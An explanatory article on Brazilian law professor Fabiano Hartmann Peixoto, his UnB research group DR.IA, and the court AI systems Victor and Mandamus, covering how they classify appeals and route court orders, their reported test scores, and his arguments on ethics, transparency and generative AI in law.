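# Fabiano Hartmann Peixoto on artificial intelligence in Brazilian law and courts

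## Who is Fabiano Hartmann Peixoto, and what is the DR.IA group?

Fabiano Hartmann Peixoto is a Brazilian law professor at the University of Brasília (UnB) who studies the use of artificial intelligence in courts. He leads the university's research group DR.IA (*Direito, Racionalidade e Inteligência Artificial*, or law, rationality and artificial intelligence). He was also academic coordinator of two court AI projects, Victor and Mandamus. Victor sorts case documents and appeals for Brazil's Supreme Court, the Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF). Mandamus drafts and assigns court orders for the state court of Roraima, in the far north of Brazil.

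That double role is the main reason to read him. When he writes about biased training data, or about which tasks a court may hand to a machine, he has working projects in mind. The double role also calls for some care, because he and his colleagues wrote much of the published record on the systems they made.

### Career

Most of the available information about his career comes from his own author's notes. The fullest is in Hartmann Peixoto's *Direito e Inteligência Artificial* (2020), a short open-access introduction to AI for lawyers. He took his doctorate in law at UnB, on a scholarship from the federal agency Capes, and did postdoctoral work at Flacso, the Latin American Faculty of Social Sciences, on whether automated decisions in immigration and refugee systems reduce global inequalities. He gives no year for either. In 2020 he taught in UnB's law faculty, in its graduate programme,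 which he coordinated, and in a professional master's course on law, regulation and public policy. In Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat's *Direito na era da inteligência artificial e impactos em direitos fundamentais* (2023), he still listed the professorship but not the coordinator's post.

Both notes list him as a member of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, the field's scholarly society, and of the advisory council of AMB-Lab, the innovation laboratory of the Brazilian judges' association. In 2020 he also described himself as a founding member of the Ibero-American Association of Law and Artificial Intelligence, which DR.IA supported from the start. That association publishes a journal on the subject.

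His most direct contact with rule-making came through the Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ), the council that oversees the administration of Brazil's courts. On 22 November 2019 the CNJ set up a working group to prepare studies and proposals on AI in the judiciary. According to the membership list Hartmann Peixoto reprints, most of the nine members were judges or CNJ officials, one was a legislative consultant to the Senate, and he was the only one appointed as a university professor. In August 2020 the CNJ issued Resolution 332, on ethics, transparency and governance in the courts' use of AI, and he published a commentary on it the same year. He does not say who drafted what, so his share in the wording is unknown.

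He has stayed active since. In 2025 he was one of eight editors of *Direito.UnB* (2025), the journal of the graduate law programme, working under an editor-in-chief, Inez Lopes. The following year Pinto and Hartmann Peixoto (2026), in *Governo digital, direito e novas tecnologias II*, collected the papers of a working group on digital government that met in Alicante, Spain, on 29 May 2026. The organiser was CONPEDI, Brazil's national council for research and graduate study in law. (The catalogue card inside the volume names three other coordinators, but it also bears the title of the companion volume I, so it looks like a copying slip.)

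His own paper at Alicante came from a laboratory on AI and electoral integrity that carries DR.IA's name. It dealt with Brazil's 2026 elections and the possibility of combining software that divides voters into very small segments with software that gauges sentiment, then generating arguments to suit each segment. This practice is distinct from fake news, and he called for more research on it and for regulation.

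### The DR.IA group

DR.IA is both a research group and a laboratory for applied projects in the graduate programme of UnB's law faculty. CNPq, the federal research council, certifies it as a research group. Its members come from law, philosophy and the exact sciences, and it has partners in Brazil and abroad. In 2020 Hartmann Peixoto described the group as modelled on an artificial neural network, a mathematical model in which many simple connected units pass signals through layers. In his description, the group's projects, reading sessions, courses and events contribute to one another, and the group is supposed to improve with each round.

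That description gives no founding date, but the group's early history overlaps with Victor's. UnB and the STF signed the Victor agreement at the start of 2018, and Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat identify DR.IA as the law faculty's part of the project team. The first volume of the group's book series, Hartmann Peixoto and Silva's *Inteligência artificial e direito* (2019), grew out of work from 2017 and 2018.

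Debora Bonat, his co-author on the 2023 article, is a professor in the same faculty. She has a doctorate from UnB and, like him, did postdoctoral work at Flacso. The 2020 description lists them both as leaders of DR.IA, and in 2023 she is listed as co-leader. She also leads a second group, ProLaw-Lab, which studies civil procedure, human rights and especially how Brazilian courts handle precedents. According to Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat, the two groups came together because the work on Victor and Mandamus had shown them that the technology's benefits and risks needed to be studied alongside human rights.

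By 2020 both groups listed the same five projects, so it makes little sense to credit any of them to only one group. Besides Victor and Mandamus, the projects were JuLIA, on the flow of cases through a court; ConFIA, on certifying that legal AI meets ethical standards; and ADA, on fair representation in the data that developers use for training.

Victor needed both legal and technical expertise, and drew on UnB's DR.IA group in the law faculty, the engineering faculty on the Gama campus, and the department of computer science. *Projeto Victor*, an undated article by Inazawa, Hartmann and other members of the team, describes a law team working with a machine-learning group, GPAM, which processed case files supplied by the STF. The article's five authors are an electronic engineer, a law professor, a computer scientist, the coordinator of GPAM and a professor of software engineering.

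The lawyers specified what the software should look for. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat write that all the technical development followed the law team's parameters and routines, which in their view made the results better suited to users. The 2019 book has a chapter on finding a working method for such a mixed team, with sections on Scrum and Extreme Programming, two ways of organising software development in short cycles.

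Alteridade, a publisher in Curitiba, publishes the book series, which has the group's full name as its title. Hartmann Peixoto wrote volume 1 with Roberta Zumblick Martins da Silva, who also worked on Victor. His volume on precedents with Bonat was in press in 2020. He wrote volume 5, *Inteligência artificial e direito* (2020), on ethics and strategy, alone. Volume 4, *Inteligência artificial* (2021), which he edited, came out a year after volume 5 and has twelve chapters by sixteen authors. His open-access introduction of 2020 belongs to a different series, on AI and the work of judges, which DR.IA published itself.

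Volume 4 is the best guide to who belonged to the circle. Twelve of its sixteen contributors, including Hartmann Peixoto, also sat on the editorial board of the 2020 introduction. Among them are Silva; Bonat; Fernanda de Carvalho Lage, who wrote with him on regulation; and Esdras Silva Pinto, who wrote the chapter on Mandamus. Such overlap within a group's own series is common enough in a young field, but it means that favourable accounts of Victor or Mandamus in these books come from close colleagues.

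### Why the courts wanted help

Brazilian courts had over 80 million cases pending at the end of 2024, and about 39 million new ones had arrived that year, according to Barroso and Mello (2025) in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário*. A case took four years on average. The congestion rate, meaning the share of the year's workload still open when the year ended, was almost 64%. Maia Filho and Junquilho started from this rate when they presented the STF's project to lawyers in *Projeto Victor*, asking how far software could reduce it.

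Brazilian courts have a large backlog even though they close nearly five times as many cases per inhabitant as European courts, according to the CNJ's summary of court statistics (CNJ, 2025). For every hundred inhabitants, Brazilian courts closed 21.07 cases in the year, and European courts closed 4.48. But Brazilian courts also received 18.55 new cases per hundred inhabitants, against 4.44 in Europe, and had 37.93 pending, against 2.58. At their current pace and with no new cases, Brazilian courts would need a year and ten months to clear their backlog, while European courts would need seven months.

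New cases rose by 61% over sixteen years while the number of judges rose by only 18%, from 13,683 to 16,108, according to CNJ figures in Campos (2026), *Morosidade é desafio para o Judiciário*. The state is among the biggest litigants, particularly in suits to collect tax debts and disputes over pensions and welfare benefits.

The stock of pending cases has recently begun to shrink. *Judiciário brasileiro alcança recorde de produtividade em 2025* (Nogueira, 2026) reported that the courts decided more cases than they received in both 2024 and 2025. In June 2026 Edson Fachin, president of both the STF and the CNJ, put the total at 75 million, according to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026). He was speaking in favour of AI in the courts, and said it would help to identify abuses of procedure and would not replace judges.

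### The STF, the CNJ and general repercussion

Fachin heads both the STF, Brazil's highest court on constitutional questions, and the CNJ. The CNJ does not decide lawsuits but makes policy for the whole judiciary, including rules on AI. Under Resolution 332, courts had to inform the CNJ when they began to research, develop or use an AI model. The CNJ issued a newer set of rules, Resolution 615, in 2025.

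Most people who reach the STF do so by appeal. A judge decides the case in a ruling called a *sentença*, and a higher court reviews it in a collective judgment, an *acórdão*. A party who loses there and believes the judgment violates the Constitution can file an extraordinary appeal (*recurso extraordinário*). The court that gave the judgment first checks whether the appeal meets the formal conditions. If it refuses to send the appeal on, the party can appeal the refusal to the STF by filing an *agravo*.

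There the appeal must also raise a constitutional question that matters beyond the two parties, a requirement known as general repercussion. Brazil added it to the Constitution in 2004, in the same amendment that created the CNJ. Coelho, in a master's dissertation on Victor, describes it as a procedural mechanism for dealing with extraordinary appeals quickly and efficiently. When the justices accept that a question has general repercussion, it becomes a numbered theme. They decide the theme once, and courts across the country apply that decision to other cases that raise the same question.

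The saving depends on somebody noticing that a new appeal belongs to an existing theme. If it does, the STF can normally send it back to the lower court, which applies the ruling on that theme or waits for one. If nobody notices, the justices may spend time on a question they have already answered. In 2017 the STF received about 400 new cases every working day, by Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat's estimate, and about a third of the workforce was busy preparing documents so that the matching could begin. The file for an appeal may include poor-quality scans, with the appeal itself somewhere among rulings, orders and attachments.

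### Supervised learning, classifiers and accuracy

A classifier is a program that sorts items, such as documents, by giving each one a single label from a fixed list. Inazawa and colleagues describe six labels for Victor's documents: extraordinary appeal, *agravo*, *sentença*, *acórdão*, *despacho* (a judge's procedural order) and a general category for everything else. Matching an appeal to a general repercussion theme is the same kind of task, with the themes as the labels.

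The developers use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data and applies them to new cases, instead of writing out rules for recognising each type. In supervised learning, the kind relevant here, people label the examples beforehand. Hartmann Peixoto compares these labels to the ones on goods in a pantry. The program predicts a label for each example, compares it with the human one and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that its next prediction is closer. It can learn only the distinctions people made in the labels, and it will learn their mistakes too.

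Developers test the trained program on documents left out of its training. Suppose that court staff label 1,000 documents by type. The developers train the program on 800 of them, then run it on the other 200 and compare its labels with the staff's. If 180 match, the accuracy is 180 out of 200, or 90%.

That figure means little unless we know how many test documents belonged to each category. If 150 of the 200 belonged to the category for everything else, a program that gave every document that label would score 75% without finding a single appeal. Developers therefore often report results for each category as well as the overall figure. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although their consequences differ greatly. Filing a routine order under the wrong type wastes a minute or two of a clerk's time, but if the program attaches an appeal to the wrong theme and nobody checks, the case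 may go back to a lower court under an unrelated ruling.

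## How do the court systems he worked on operate, and how well did they perform?

Victor began with an agreement that the STF's director-general, Eduardo Toledo, and UnB's rector, Márcia Abrahão, signed in 2018. Its aims, as quoted in *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal* (Coelho, 2025), were for UnB to build machine-learning models for the most frequent general repercussion themes, and for the STF to add these models to its own software to help staff identify the theme of each new appeal. The project is named after Victor Nunes Leal, a justice from 1960 to 1969 who organised the court's case law into short numbered statements.

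Hartmann Peixoto called Victor a "thematic classifier" in a May 2021 interview with Grespan, Konda and da Silva in *A construção da inteligência artificial a serviço do Poder Judiciário brasileiro*. He explained that once the justices have decided a theme, the software does what a clerk would do and looks for similarities between a new case and the court's settled positions. His description was more modest than that of the newspaper Estadão, which, as he and Bonat recall, introduced Victor in June 2018 as the "12th justice" of the eleven-member court.

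### Who did what

The law faculty coordinated the work, and the STF left the choice of researchers to the university. The lawyers prepared the examples used to train the software. They marked where each document began and ended, identified its type and noted the features that distinguished the types. For the first experiments, four specialist lawyers labelled 6,814 documents by hand. STF staff labelled the much larger collection that came later. The engineers and computer scientists extracted the text, then chose, trained and tested the models.

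Hartmann Peixoto, the academic coordinator, avoided taking sole credit for the system. In the 2021 interview, he said that neither one person nor many people from a single field could carry out such a project.

Hartmann Peixoto's name appears on early technical papers. *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court* (Braz, Silva and colleagues, 2018) lists him last of sixteen authors, just after Roberta Zumblick Martins da Silva. Both also contributed to another 2018 paper, on a different kind of neural network, which won a best-paper award at a conference on forensic computer science. He did not co-write the largest study, *VICTOR* (Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues, 2020), whose four authors all came from engineering and computer science. He also did not co-write the follow-up, *Sequence-aware multimodal page classification of Brazilian legal documents*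 (Luz de Araujo, de Almeida and colleagues, 2022), which added page images to the text. The papers fit his own account that he coordinated the project and shared in its early publications, but there is no sign that he designed the models.

### From a scanned file to a theme

Courts with different electronic systems send cases to the STF, mostly as PDF files of scanned pages with stamps, stains and handwriting. About one file in ten is a volume of several documents with no index. Hartmann Peixoto said in 2021 that the team had not foreseen these unindexed volumes and had to add computer vision to the project to deal with the poor quality of the files.

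The software first checks whether a file contains digital text or only images. If it finds only images, or text too garbled to use, a character-recognition program called Tesseract turns the images into text. The software then removes scanning errors, breaks sentences into smaller units and reduces related words to a common stem. It also turns each reference to a statute into a single word, so "Lei 11.419" becomes LEI_11419.

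Next it separates the documents and sorts them into the six types. Inazawa and colleagues describe the document sorter and the image-to-text conversion as by-products useful to the court, since staff could now search and edit the files.

The last step is to match the appeal to a theme. An appeal can belong to more than one theme, so Luz de Araujo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each. Each classifier scores the appeal from 0 to 1, and the program attaches the theme if the score reaches 0.5.

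Their collection covered the 28 most frequent themes and grouped all others into one further category. Hartmann Peixoto recalled that the STF had a little over 600 themes when the project began and more than a thousand by 2021. The 28 accounted for far more of the caseload than their number suggests, but in one test set, 832 of the 1,486 theme labels still belonged to the category for all others. For those appeals, even a perfect classifier could only have shown that the theme was not one of the 28.

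### How the models did in tests

Braz and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network that processes a text both forwards and backwards to take account of the words on either side of each word. They gave it only the first 1,000 words or symbols of each document, usually about a page. The first page tends to show what a document is, and stopping there saved a lot of time. Character recognition took about a second per page on each processor core, while the network classified a document in less than two thousandths of a second.

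They trained the network on 70% of the labelled documents, used 20% to check their design choices and kept the remaining 10%, 682 documents, for the final test. The network labelled 574 of these correctly, or 84%. It recognised 104 of the 110 *sentenças*. It did worst on extraordinary appeals, the documents at the centre of the project, recognising 44 of 63 and labelling 12 of the others as *agravos*.

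The papers report most results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of items the program assigns to a category that belong there, and recall is the share of the category's items that the program finds. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For extraordinary appeals, precision was 0.77 and recall was 0.70, so F1 was 0.73.

The 2020 study was a tougher test because the software had to label every page, not only the start of each document. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used 45,532 appeals, containing 692,966 documents and about 4.6 million pages. In the main test for document types, 91% of the pages belonged to the category "other". The best method combined two models. A convolutional network detected short runs of words that helped identify a page's type, and a second model then used the order of the pages, because a page from a ruling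 is usually next to another page from the same ruling.

| Document type | F1 per document, Braz and colleagues | F1 per page, Luz de Araujo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary appeal | 73 | 74 |
| *Agravo* | 83 | 63 |
| *Sentença* | 93 | 78 |
| *Acórdão* | 79 | 75 |
| *Despacho* | 78 | 63 |
| Other | 87 | 98 |

The two columns show scores for different tasks, so the lower scores in 2020 do not mean the software got worse. Because "other" is so common, a program that labeled every page "other" would have an average F1 of 87 when categories are weighted by size, but only 16 when all six are weighted equally. The combined method scored 75 with equal weighting.

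Results were better for classifying themes. The best model was XGBoost, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each meant to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It used word frequencies because whole case files were too long for the neural networks. Its average F1 across the 29 categories was 88, though scores for single themes ranged from 69 to almost 100.

Experts at the court expected the pages in the "other" category to reveal little about an appeal's theme, but when the researchers tested this, the model trained with those pages had an average F1 of 74, against 66 for the model trained without them. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat credit much of Victor's quality to the law team's close direction of the technical work. That may well be right for the labels and the choice of task, but following the legal experts' advice in this experiment would have made the results worse.

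The researchers put their code and data online, on a page titled *Victor*, so outsiders can repeat these tests. They can check only the published research this way, and the version inside the STF may behave differently.

### The figures for speed and accuracy

Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat report that about 400 new cases arrived each day in 2017, and that preparing them occupied a third of the workforce (probably of the Judicial Secretariat, the office the project studied). They say the system does hours or days of human work in a few seconds, with one cycle taking about 5 seconds. They give its mean accuracy as 0.911 over 28 classes in August 2019. This is probably a score for matching themes, since the dataset has 28 themes. The figure was more than three years old when they published it in 2023.

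The 5-second figure is hard to interpret. Appeals in the 2020 collection averaged about 100 pages, and at one second per page, a single processor core would need well over a minute just to convert a fully scanned file to text. Presumably the figure is for many cores working at once or excludes some of this preparation, but Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat do not specify which.

If 400 items arrived in a day and each had exactly one correct label, the software would mislabel about 36 of them at 91.1% accuracy (400 × 0.089 = 35.6).

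This is only an illustration. Many of the 400 new cases would not have been extraordinary appeals, and some appeals have more than one theme. The mix of themes on a given day may be easier or harder than the mix in the test, and staff who review the software's suggestions will catch some of the mistakes.

Mean accuracy also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Thirty-six mistakes scattered over many themes would be a nuisance, but if most were in one theme, they would repeatedly harm the same group of litigants. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat don't report scores for separate classes or the size of the test set.

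They do not measure the time saved in real use either. Braz and colleagues cite an STF estimate that analysing the roughly 42,000 cases that arrived every six months would take 22,000 working hours, or about half an hour per case. The time saved is that half hour minus the time a person spends opening the file and checking the suggestion, which the five seconds of computing time does not include.

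In the 2021 interview, Hartmann Peixoto offered a sensible standard for judging Victor. He said that it is fallible because it reproduces patterns set by fallible people, and that it should be judged on whether it makes fewer mistakes than they do and whether its mistakes create an unacceptable risk. Clerks who spend all day opening PDFs and comparing them with a list of themes surely make many mistakes, but he and Bonat give no error rate for clerks doing the same task. The 0.911 figure is therefore not enough to establish that Victor meets this standard.

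### What became of Victor

It is not clear when the STF began to use Victor in its daily work. Braz and colleagues cite an August 2018 notice in which the court announced that the system had started operating. Yet Inazawa and colleagues still wrote of what they hoped it would achieve "once in production", and the publication list in DR.IA's *The Victor AI Project (The Brazilian Federal Supreme Court/University of Brasilia)* dates their article to 2019. The announcement probably marked a first working version. UnB and the STF later extended the project through 2020 and widened its scope, and in 2021 Grespan and colleagues described Victor as installed and running.

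The most direct account of Victor's recent status comes from the court's answers to eleven questions from Coelho, which he received on 11 June 2025. The court said that Victor was fully deployed and that UnB no longer worked on it. Victor suggested a theme as soon as an appeal entered STF Digital, the court's electronic case system, and an analyst then checked whether the theme fitted. For the themes with the most new cases, the court said the suggestions were right about 90% of the time.

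According to the court, Victor automatically stops suggesting themes that seldom come up, so staff have to recognise those without its help. The 90% therefore applies to the easier part of the job, which matters when comparing it with the 2019 score.

In his summary, Coelho credits Victor with significant gains in efficiency, but he is more doubtful in his chapter on the court's answers. He writes there that the gains are known mostly from official statements and supported by few numbers. He also asks whether Victor saves any work overall if legal staff still check every suggestion and the court now needs technical staff too. This seems too pessimistic, since confirming a correct suggestion is usually quicker than searching a list of a thousand themes. But nobody can settle the question without timings from before and after Victor's introduction, and the STF told him that it did not regularly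 publish an account of Victor's performance.

Of the sources here, his dissertation comes closest to an outside assessment, but he still relied heavily on insiders. He based his history of the project on an article by Hartmann Peixoto and a doctoral thesis that Hartmann Peixoto had supervised, and the 90% figure comes from the court itself. The business school and research foundation FGV (2025) included the STF in a wider survey of AI in the courts, but it also relied on information from the courts.

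The project's own publicity is much less cautious. DR.IA promises on its web page that Victor "guarantees a faster and safer process", on the grounds that enforcing court warrants is a major obstacle to justice. Mandamus was the project meant to solve that problem, and somebody seems to have copied the text from a description of it.

Victor was the first of several AI tools at the STF. In 2022 the court introduced Rafa, which sorts cases according to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. VitórIA, introduced in 2023, groups similar cases so that the justices can spot a new recurring dispute, decide one example and send the others back to the lower courts. Victor can only recognise themes that already exist.

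The STF launched the next tool, MARIA, on 16 December 2024 as its first generative AI system (Correio da Manhã, 2024). Coelho lists three initial uses: drafting the summaries that head judgments, drafting reports on appeals, and making a first analysis of complaints that a lower court has disobeyed an STF ruling. The developers also built a function for drafting decisions, but Luís Roberto Barroso, then the court's president, did not release it. Barroso and Mello explain that he thought the idea was not yet mature enough and lacked a rigorous code of ethics, though they expect such use to become inevitable.

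Their article, which cites sources consulted as late as January 2026, still lists Victor among the court's main tools and describes all of them as working under human supervision. Barroso is not a neutral observer, but on this point he agrees with the answers Coelho received. By then Victor was a fairly modest part of a larger system, and the STF ran it without the university that had built it.

### Mandamus and JuLIA

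Mandamus deals with notifying people after a judge has made a decision. In Brazil the court issues a *mandado*, a written order that an officer of the court carries out, for example by delivering a summons. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat trace the project to the "dead time" in this process at the Roraima state court. Preparing the orders took a lot of work, and officers left some unserved and served others incorrectly.

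The system has two parts. The first works in the office that supports the judge. The team tagged past orders and judges' decisions to teach the software which kind of order follows from each kind of decision. When the judge returns a case file to the office, the software reads the decision and immediately proposes the appropriate order. Hartmann Peixoto said in 2021 that the team started with the orders the court issued most often and the most routine procedures.

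The second part works in the central unit that hands out orders to officers. It uses GPS data from the court's mobile app to find the officer closest to the place of service and assigns the order to that person. The software reorders the queue every 10 minutes to account for officers' movements and new orders.

The target was well chosen. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat cite 2010 research with Ipea, a federal research institute, which found that switching to electronic files had made little difference to how long tax-collection cases took in the federal courts. The longest delays came from failed attempts to find debtors or their assets, and faster paperwork alone does little to shorten those.

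Mandamus may not help with all of it either, because sending the nearest officer saves travel but doesn't help if the person has moved away. The design includes a way to locate the recipient as well as the officer, but Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat do not explain how it would find someone whose address the court does not have.

Neither the 2023 article nor the 2021 interview gives measured results for Mandamus, not even incomplete scores like those for Victor. Useful measures would include how often staff accept a proposed order unchanged, and how long service took before and after the system was introduced. The 2023 article describes several of the system's functions in the future tense, so it is unclear how much of the design was in daily use by then.

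JuLIA takes the same approach to a whole court. Its researchers map how cases move through each stage of case management and look for places where AI could make the work faster or better. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat call this field "jurisdictional logistics". Hartmann Peixoto coordinates the project, which they present as research that builds on the ideas behind Mandamus. They do not describe a finished system or report any results.

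## What does he argue about AI, ethics and legal decisions?

Hartmann Peixoto was already writing about AI in the courts while the Victor team was training its models. He argues most often, usually with Bonat, that AI should support the people who do legal work, not replace them. He attaches conditions to this, and the hardest to meet is that a human authority must be able to check the explanation for what the software does.

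### The books of 2019 and 2020

Hartmann Peixoto and Silva named the three parts of their 2019 book after the stages of a computer program: input, process and output. The input chapters cover legal reasoning, the history of AI in law and how human and artificial intelligence differ. The process chapters cover algorithms, algorithmic transparency and machine learning, including the importance of the dataset and the care needed to avoid biased results. The output chapters cover law firms, courts and a working method for mixed teams of lawyers and engineers. In the preface, they note that some writers compare AI to electricity or the internet, while others warn about its misuse.

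One section treats AI as a "self optimization concept" for judges. In later work with Bonat, Hartmann Peixoto uses the same English phrase for software that helps people change and improve the way they work.

The book also covers general AI (a system that could handle many kinds of task) and superintelligence (one that would far exceed human ability). Its contents page lists the threat to humanity under "myths in AI" and pairs superintelligence with an "apocalyptic vision". The wording is sceptical, but headings are not enough to show whether the two writers think superintelligence is possible or how dangerous they think it would be.

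Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat (2023) were clearer in *GPTs e Direito*, where they responded to a newspaper column that called for slower innovation and for something like a leash and muzzle on AI. They argued that human curiosity and creativity make a slowdown implausible, and that believing in a moratorium would deny humanity itself. In the same passage, they wrote that it was right to examine the risks. Their argument is too hasty, since curious people have accepted limits on other kinds of research. It also doesn't address whether a slowdown would be good if governments could arrange one.

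He also rejects alarmism about AI. In *Inteligência Artificial Generativa no direito*, Pádua and Hartmann Peixoto (2025) list "apocalyptic alarmism" as one of three mistaken attitudes to AI, along with gloom about anything new and being carried away by technology. The classification comes from an earlier book by Sérgio Rodrigo de Pádua.

In his own 2020 book, Hartmann Peixoto turned from explaining AI to setting rules for it. He covered guidelines from the OECD, the G20 and the European Union, and the approaches of the United States, Germany and Canada, and finished by sketching an "ethical architecture" for legal AI with 14 principles. Some, such as security and data privacy, appear in most such lists. Others are more specific to building a system, such as authentic datasets, fair representation in development, and permanent adjustment with a guarantee of continuity. He also wants developers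 to define exactly where a system may be used and to test its safety throughout its life.

The list, which Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat reproduce in their 2023 article on fundamental rights, does not rank the principles, which matters when two of them conflict. For example, publishing the case files used to train a court's software would serve transparency but could expose private details of the people in them.

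### Speed and access to justice

In the same article, Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat begin their case for AI in the courts with the disappointing results of electronic filing. The federal appeals court for southern Brazil adopted it in 2003, and judges, lawyers and litigants expected computers to end delays. According to the article, the files merely moved from a physical space to a virtual one because nobody had rethought the procedures. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat also mention studies that warn that the technology may distance people from the courts and strengthen systems that marginalise them.

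They want AI to take on the repetitive work so that staff can concentrate on tasks that need judgment. They quote earlier research on how long such work takes. A clerk who works six hours a day and needs 20.8 minutes on average to register a case could in theory register 17.3 cases a day. The researchers warned against expecting that number from anyone, because some loss of efficiency is normal for people.

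Jurisdictional logistics, the idea behind JuLIA, helps to define which work they mean. In the GPT article, Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat use it to focus on delays in a case that are unrelated to the time a judge needs to decide it. Mandamus applies the idea, and the two report an estimate that it shortens the average case by 6 to 12 months, but they do not give the calculation.

Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat are more cautious about the decision itself, because judging is a power over people's lives that humans have always exercised. They welcome the unease about handing any of that power to a machine, since it forces researchers to discuss the matter. They would still let software assist a judge, as long as its developers build it on democratic values and it adds to the judge's work instead of taking it over.

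Access to justice once meant mainly that people could bring a claim, have a lawyer and not be kept out by the cost. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat say it now also includes a ruling on the merits that gives effect to the right claimed. Victor fits this wider meaning a little awkwardly, because it speeds up a filter that keeps repeated questions away from the justices, and if a case is mismatched and nobody notices, the litigant only gets the wrong answer sooner. Their condition for saving time, a commitment to fundamental rights, therefore matters in practice.

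Reforms in 2004 and 2015 gave precedents more weight in Brazilian law. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat say many judges accept this in principle but see it as interference in how they interpret the law, and they think some judges are worried about losing power. Software that matches appeals to precedents would presumably meet the same resistance. Their remedy is to bring AI into law-school courses and research, which they call crucial if AI is to work well in Brazilian courts.

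### Refugees and border control

Border control is the hard case in Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat's argument. They accept that software could greatly help border officials, because people make more than a billion trips a year. But if a mistake leads a country to turn away a refugee who is in danger at home, the refugee could die.

They draw on *Bots at the Gate*, a 2018 report on Canada's immigration system by Petra Molnar and Lex Gill of the University of Toronto. It sets out five jobs for the software, from light to heavy:

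- sorting cases by risk, priority or complexity
- producing scores for an official to consider
- flagging cases for a person to investigate
- recommending whether to approve an application
- making the whole administrative decision

Refugee claims are often subtle, and a program can miss what matters in them or repeat old prejudices. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat worry most about the procedure in which the program would be used. Border decisions tend to be final, with few reasons given and little chance of appeal, and governments often treat information about how they make these decisions as a matter of national security. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat write that under those conditions AI is at the very least a great risk to fundamental rights.

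They want governments to tell the public about the benefits, risks and precautions, and to build systems that others can audit, but they do not ask for a ban. This approach to risk is sensible because it considers what happens after an error as well as how often errors occur. It also means that the lighter jobs on the list need watching, because an official with a long queue may follow a score almost automatically, and the applicant may never learn that a score was used.

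### Transparency, explainability and Victor

Suppose Victor suggests the wrong theme for an appeal. With transparency, the appellant's lawyer could find out that the court uses Victor, what data trained it and how often it makes mistakes on that theme. With explainability, the lawyer could learn why the software chose that theme for this appeal. A court could publish all of its code without giving an understandable reason for any single result, or give a good reason for one result without disclosing the software's error rates.

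Hartmann Peixoto asks for both transparency and explainability. He lists transparency among his 14 principles, and explainability among the purposes and parameters that go with them. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat write that any autonomous system involved in a decision must provide a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. They also require a way to appeal and a real possibility of identifying and recording errors.

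They do not define "satisfactory" or say whether the litigant should receive the explanation too, though it is difficult to appeal against reasons you have never seen. The best theme classifier in the published research on Victor used word frequencies, so a program could probably list the words that raised an appeal's score. That list might help a clerk check the suggestion, but the litigant would want to know whether the two cases raise the same constitutional question, which the list cannot show.

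The European ethical charter on AI in courts, which the CNJ cited in its 2020 rules, gives an order of preference. According to Morais and Silva (2022), in *Projeto Victor e MCDA-C*, developers should choose full transparency where they can, for instance through open code and documentation. If commercial secrecy prevents this, they must explain clearly how the system reaches its results. Courts must also tell people that AI is in use and let them object. (This Silva is Eduarda Perini da Silva, not his co-author of 2019.)

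Two Brazilian studies from 2025 assessed Victor against standards like these, and both were mildly favourable. In CONPEDI's *Direito, governança e novas tecnologias IV*, Silveira, Ribeiro and Freitas concluded that Victor was in line with the charter and the CNJ's 2020 rules but needed constant monitoring and strict human control, especially over how it processes data and whether the data are representative. They found that the court had not delegated its judgment to the program. Victor identifies the subject of an appeal, and the court's president still makes the decision.

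Silveira and colleagues also write that the project's second stage aimed to have the software replace the analysts who read the main documents. "Support, not replacement" therefore describes Victor's role for judges better than its role for analysts, although the STF now has an analyst check each suggestion. Their account of how Victor works relies mostly on texts from 2018, so their verdict applies more to the original design than to the system the court runs today.

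In the other study, *Inteligência artificial, regulação e transparência*, Cosati (2025) asked whether Victor meets the transparency requirements in the AI bill. Cosati used categories from the American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, including reasoned transparency, which requires an authority to justify what it does but not to reveal everything about it. Cosati concluded that Victor can meet this requirement without compromising security or the public interest.

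The research version of Victor, which has public code and data, comes closer to Hartmann Peixoto's standard of transparency than the version in daily use, on which the STF does not report regularly.

Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat had already given a general answer to the charge that AI is opaque. They argued that developers can lay out a system's structure in advance, which makes it easier to see how a decision takes shape, to audit it and to plan for errors. This is an advantage over a clerk's unrecorded habits. But the argument applies less well to machine learning, where results depend largely on weights that the program sets during training.

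An independent certificate could help here. ConFIA, a project Hartmann Peixoto coordinates, aims to produce criteria for certifying that those who develop or use legal AI meet ethical standards. Its name combines *confiança* (trust) with IA, the Portuguese abbreviation for AI. In 2023 Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat described this aim but did not list the criteria or say who would award the certificate. An assessor could fairly easily check error rates for each theme, or whether a court keeps a log of corrections, but solidarity and republicanism, which are also among the 14 principles, would be much harder to test. Someone other than DR.IA should assess Victor and Mandamus, because DR.IA helped to build them.

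### Generative AI

Generative AI is a harder test of the idea that AI only supports people, because it writes new text, including text that looks like a judge's ruling, while Victor chooses labels from a fixed list.

In their article on GPTs, the family of language models behind ChatGPT, Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat started from a study of the American labour market by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The study estimated that about 80% of workers were in occupations where at least 10% of tasks were exposed to GPTs, and that 19% were in occupations where more than half of tasks were exposed. Better-paid occupations were generally more exposed, while work that relied on science or critical thinking was less exposed.

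Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat adapted this to Brazilian law. They took 45 legal activities that depend heavily on data and gave each one 2 points. They then subtracted a point if scientific knowledge made up most of the activity, and another if critical analysis did. Nineteen activities, or 42.2%, kept both points, and they expect GPTs to affect these most. These activities include issuing procedural orders, following the progress of cases and spotting repeated claims, but not deciding court cases.

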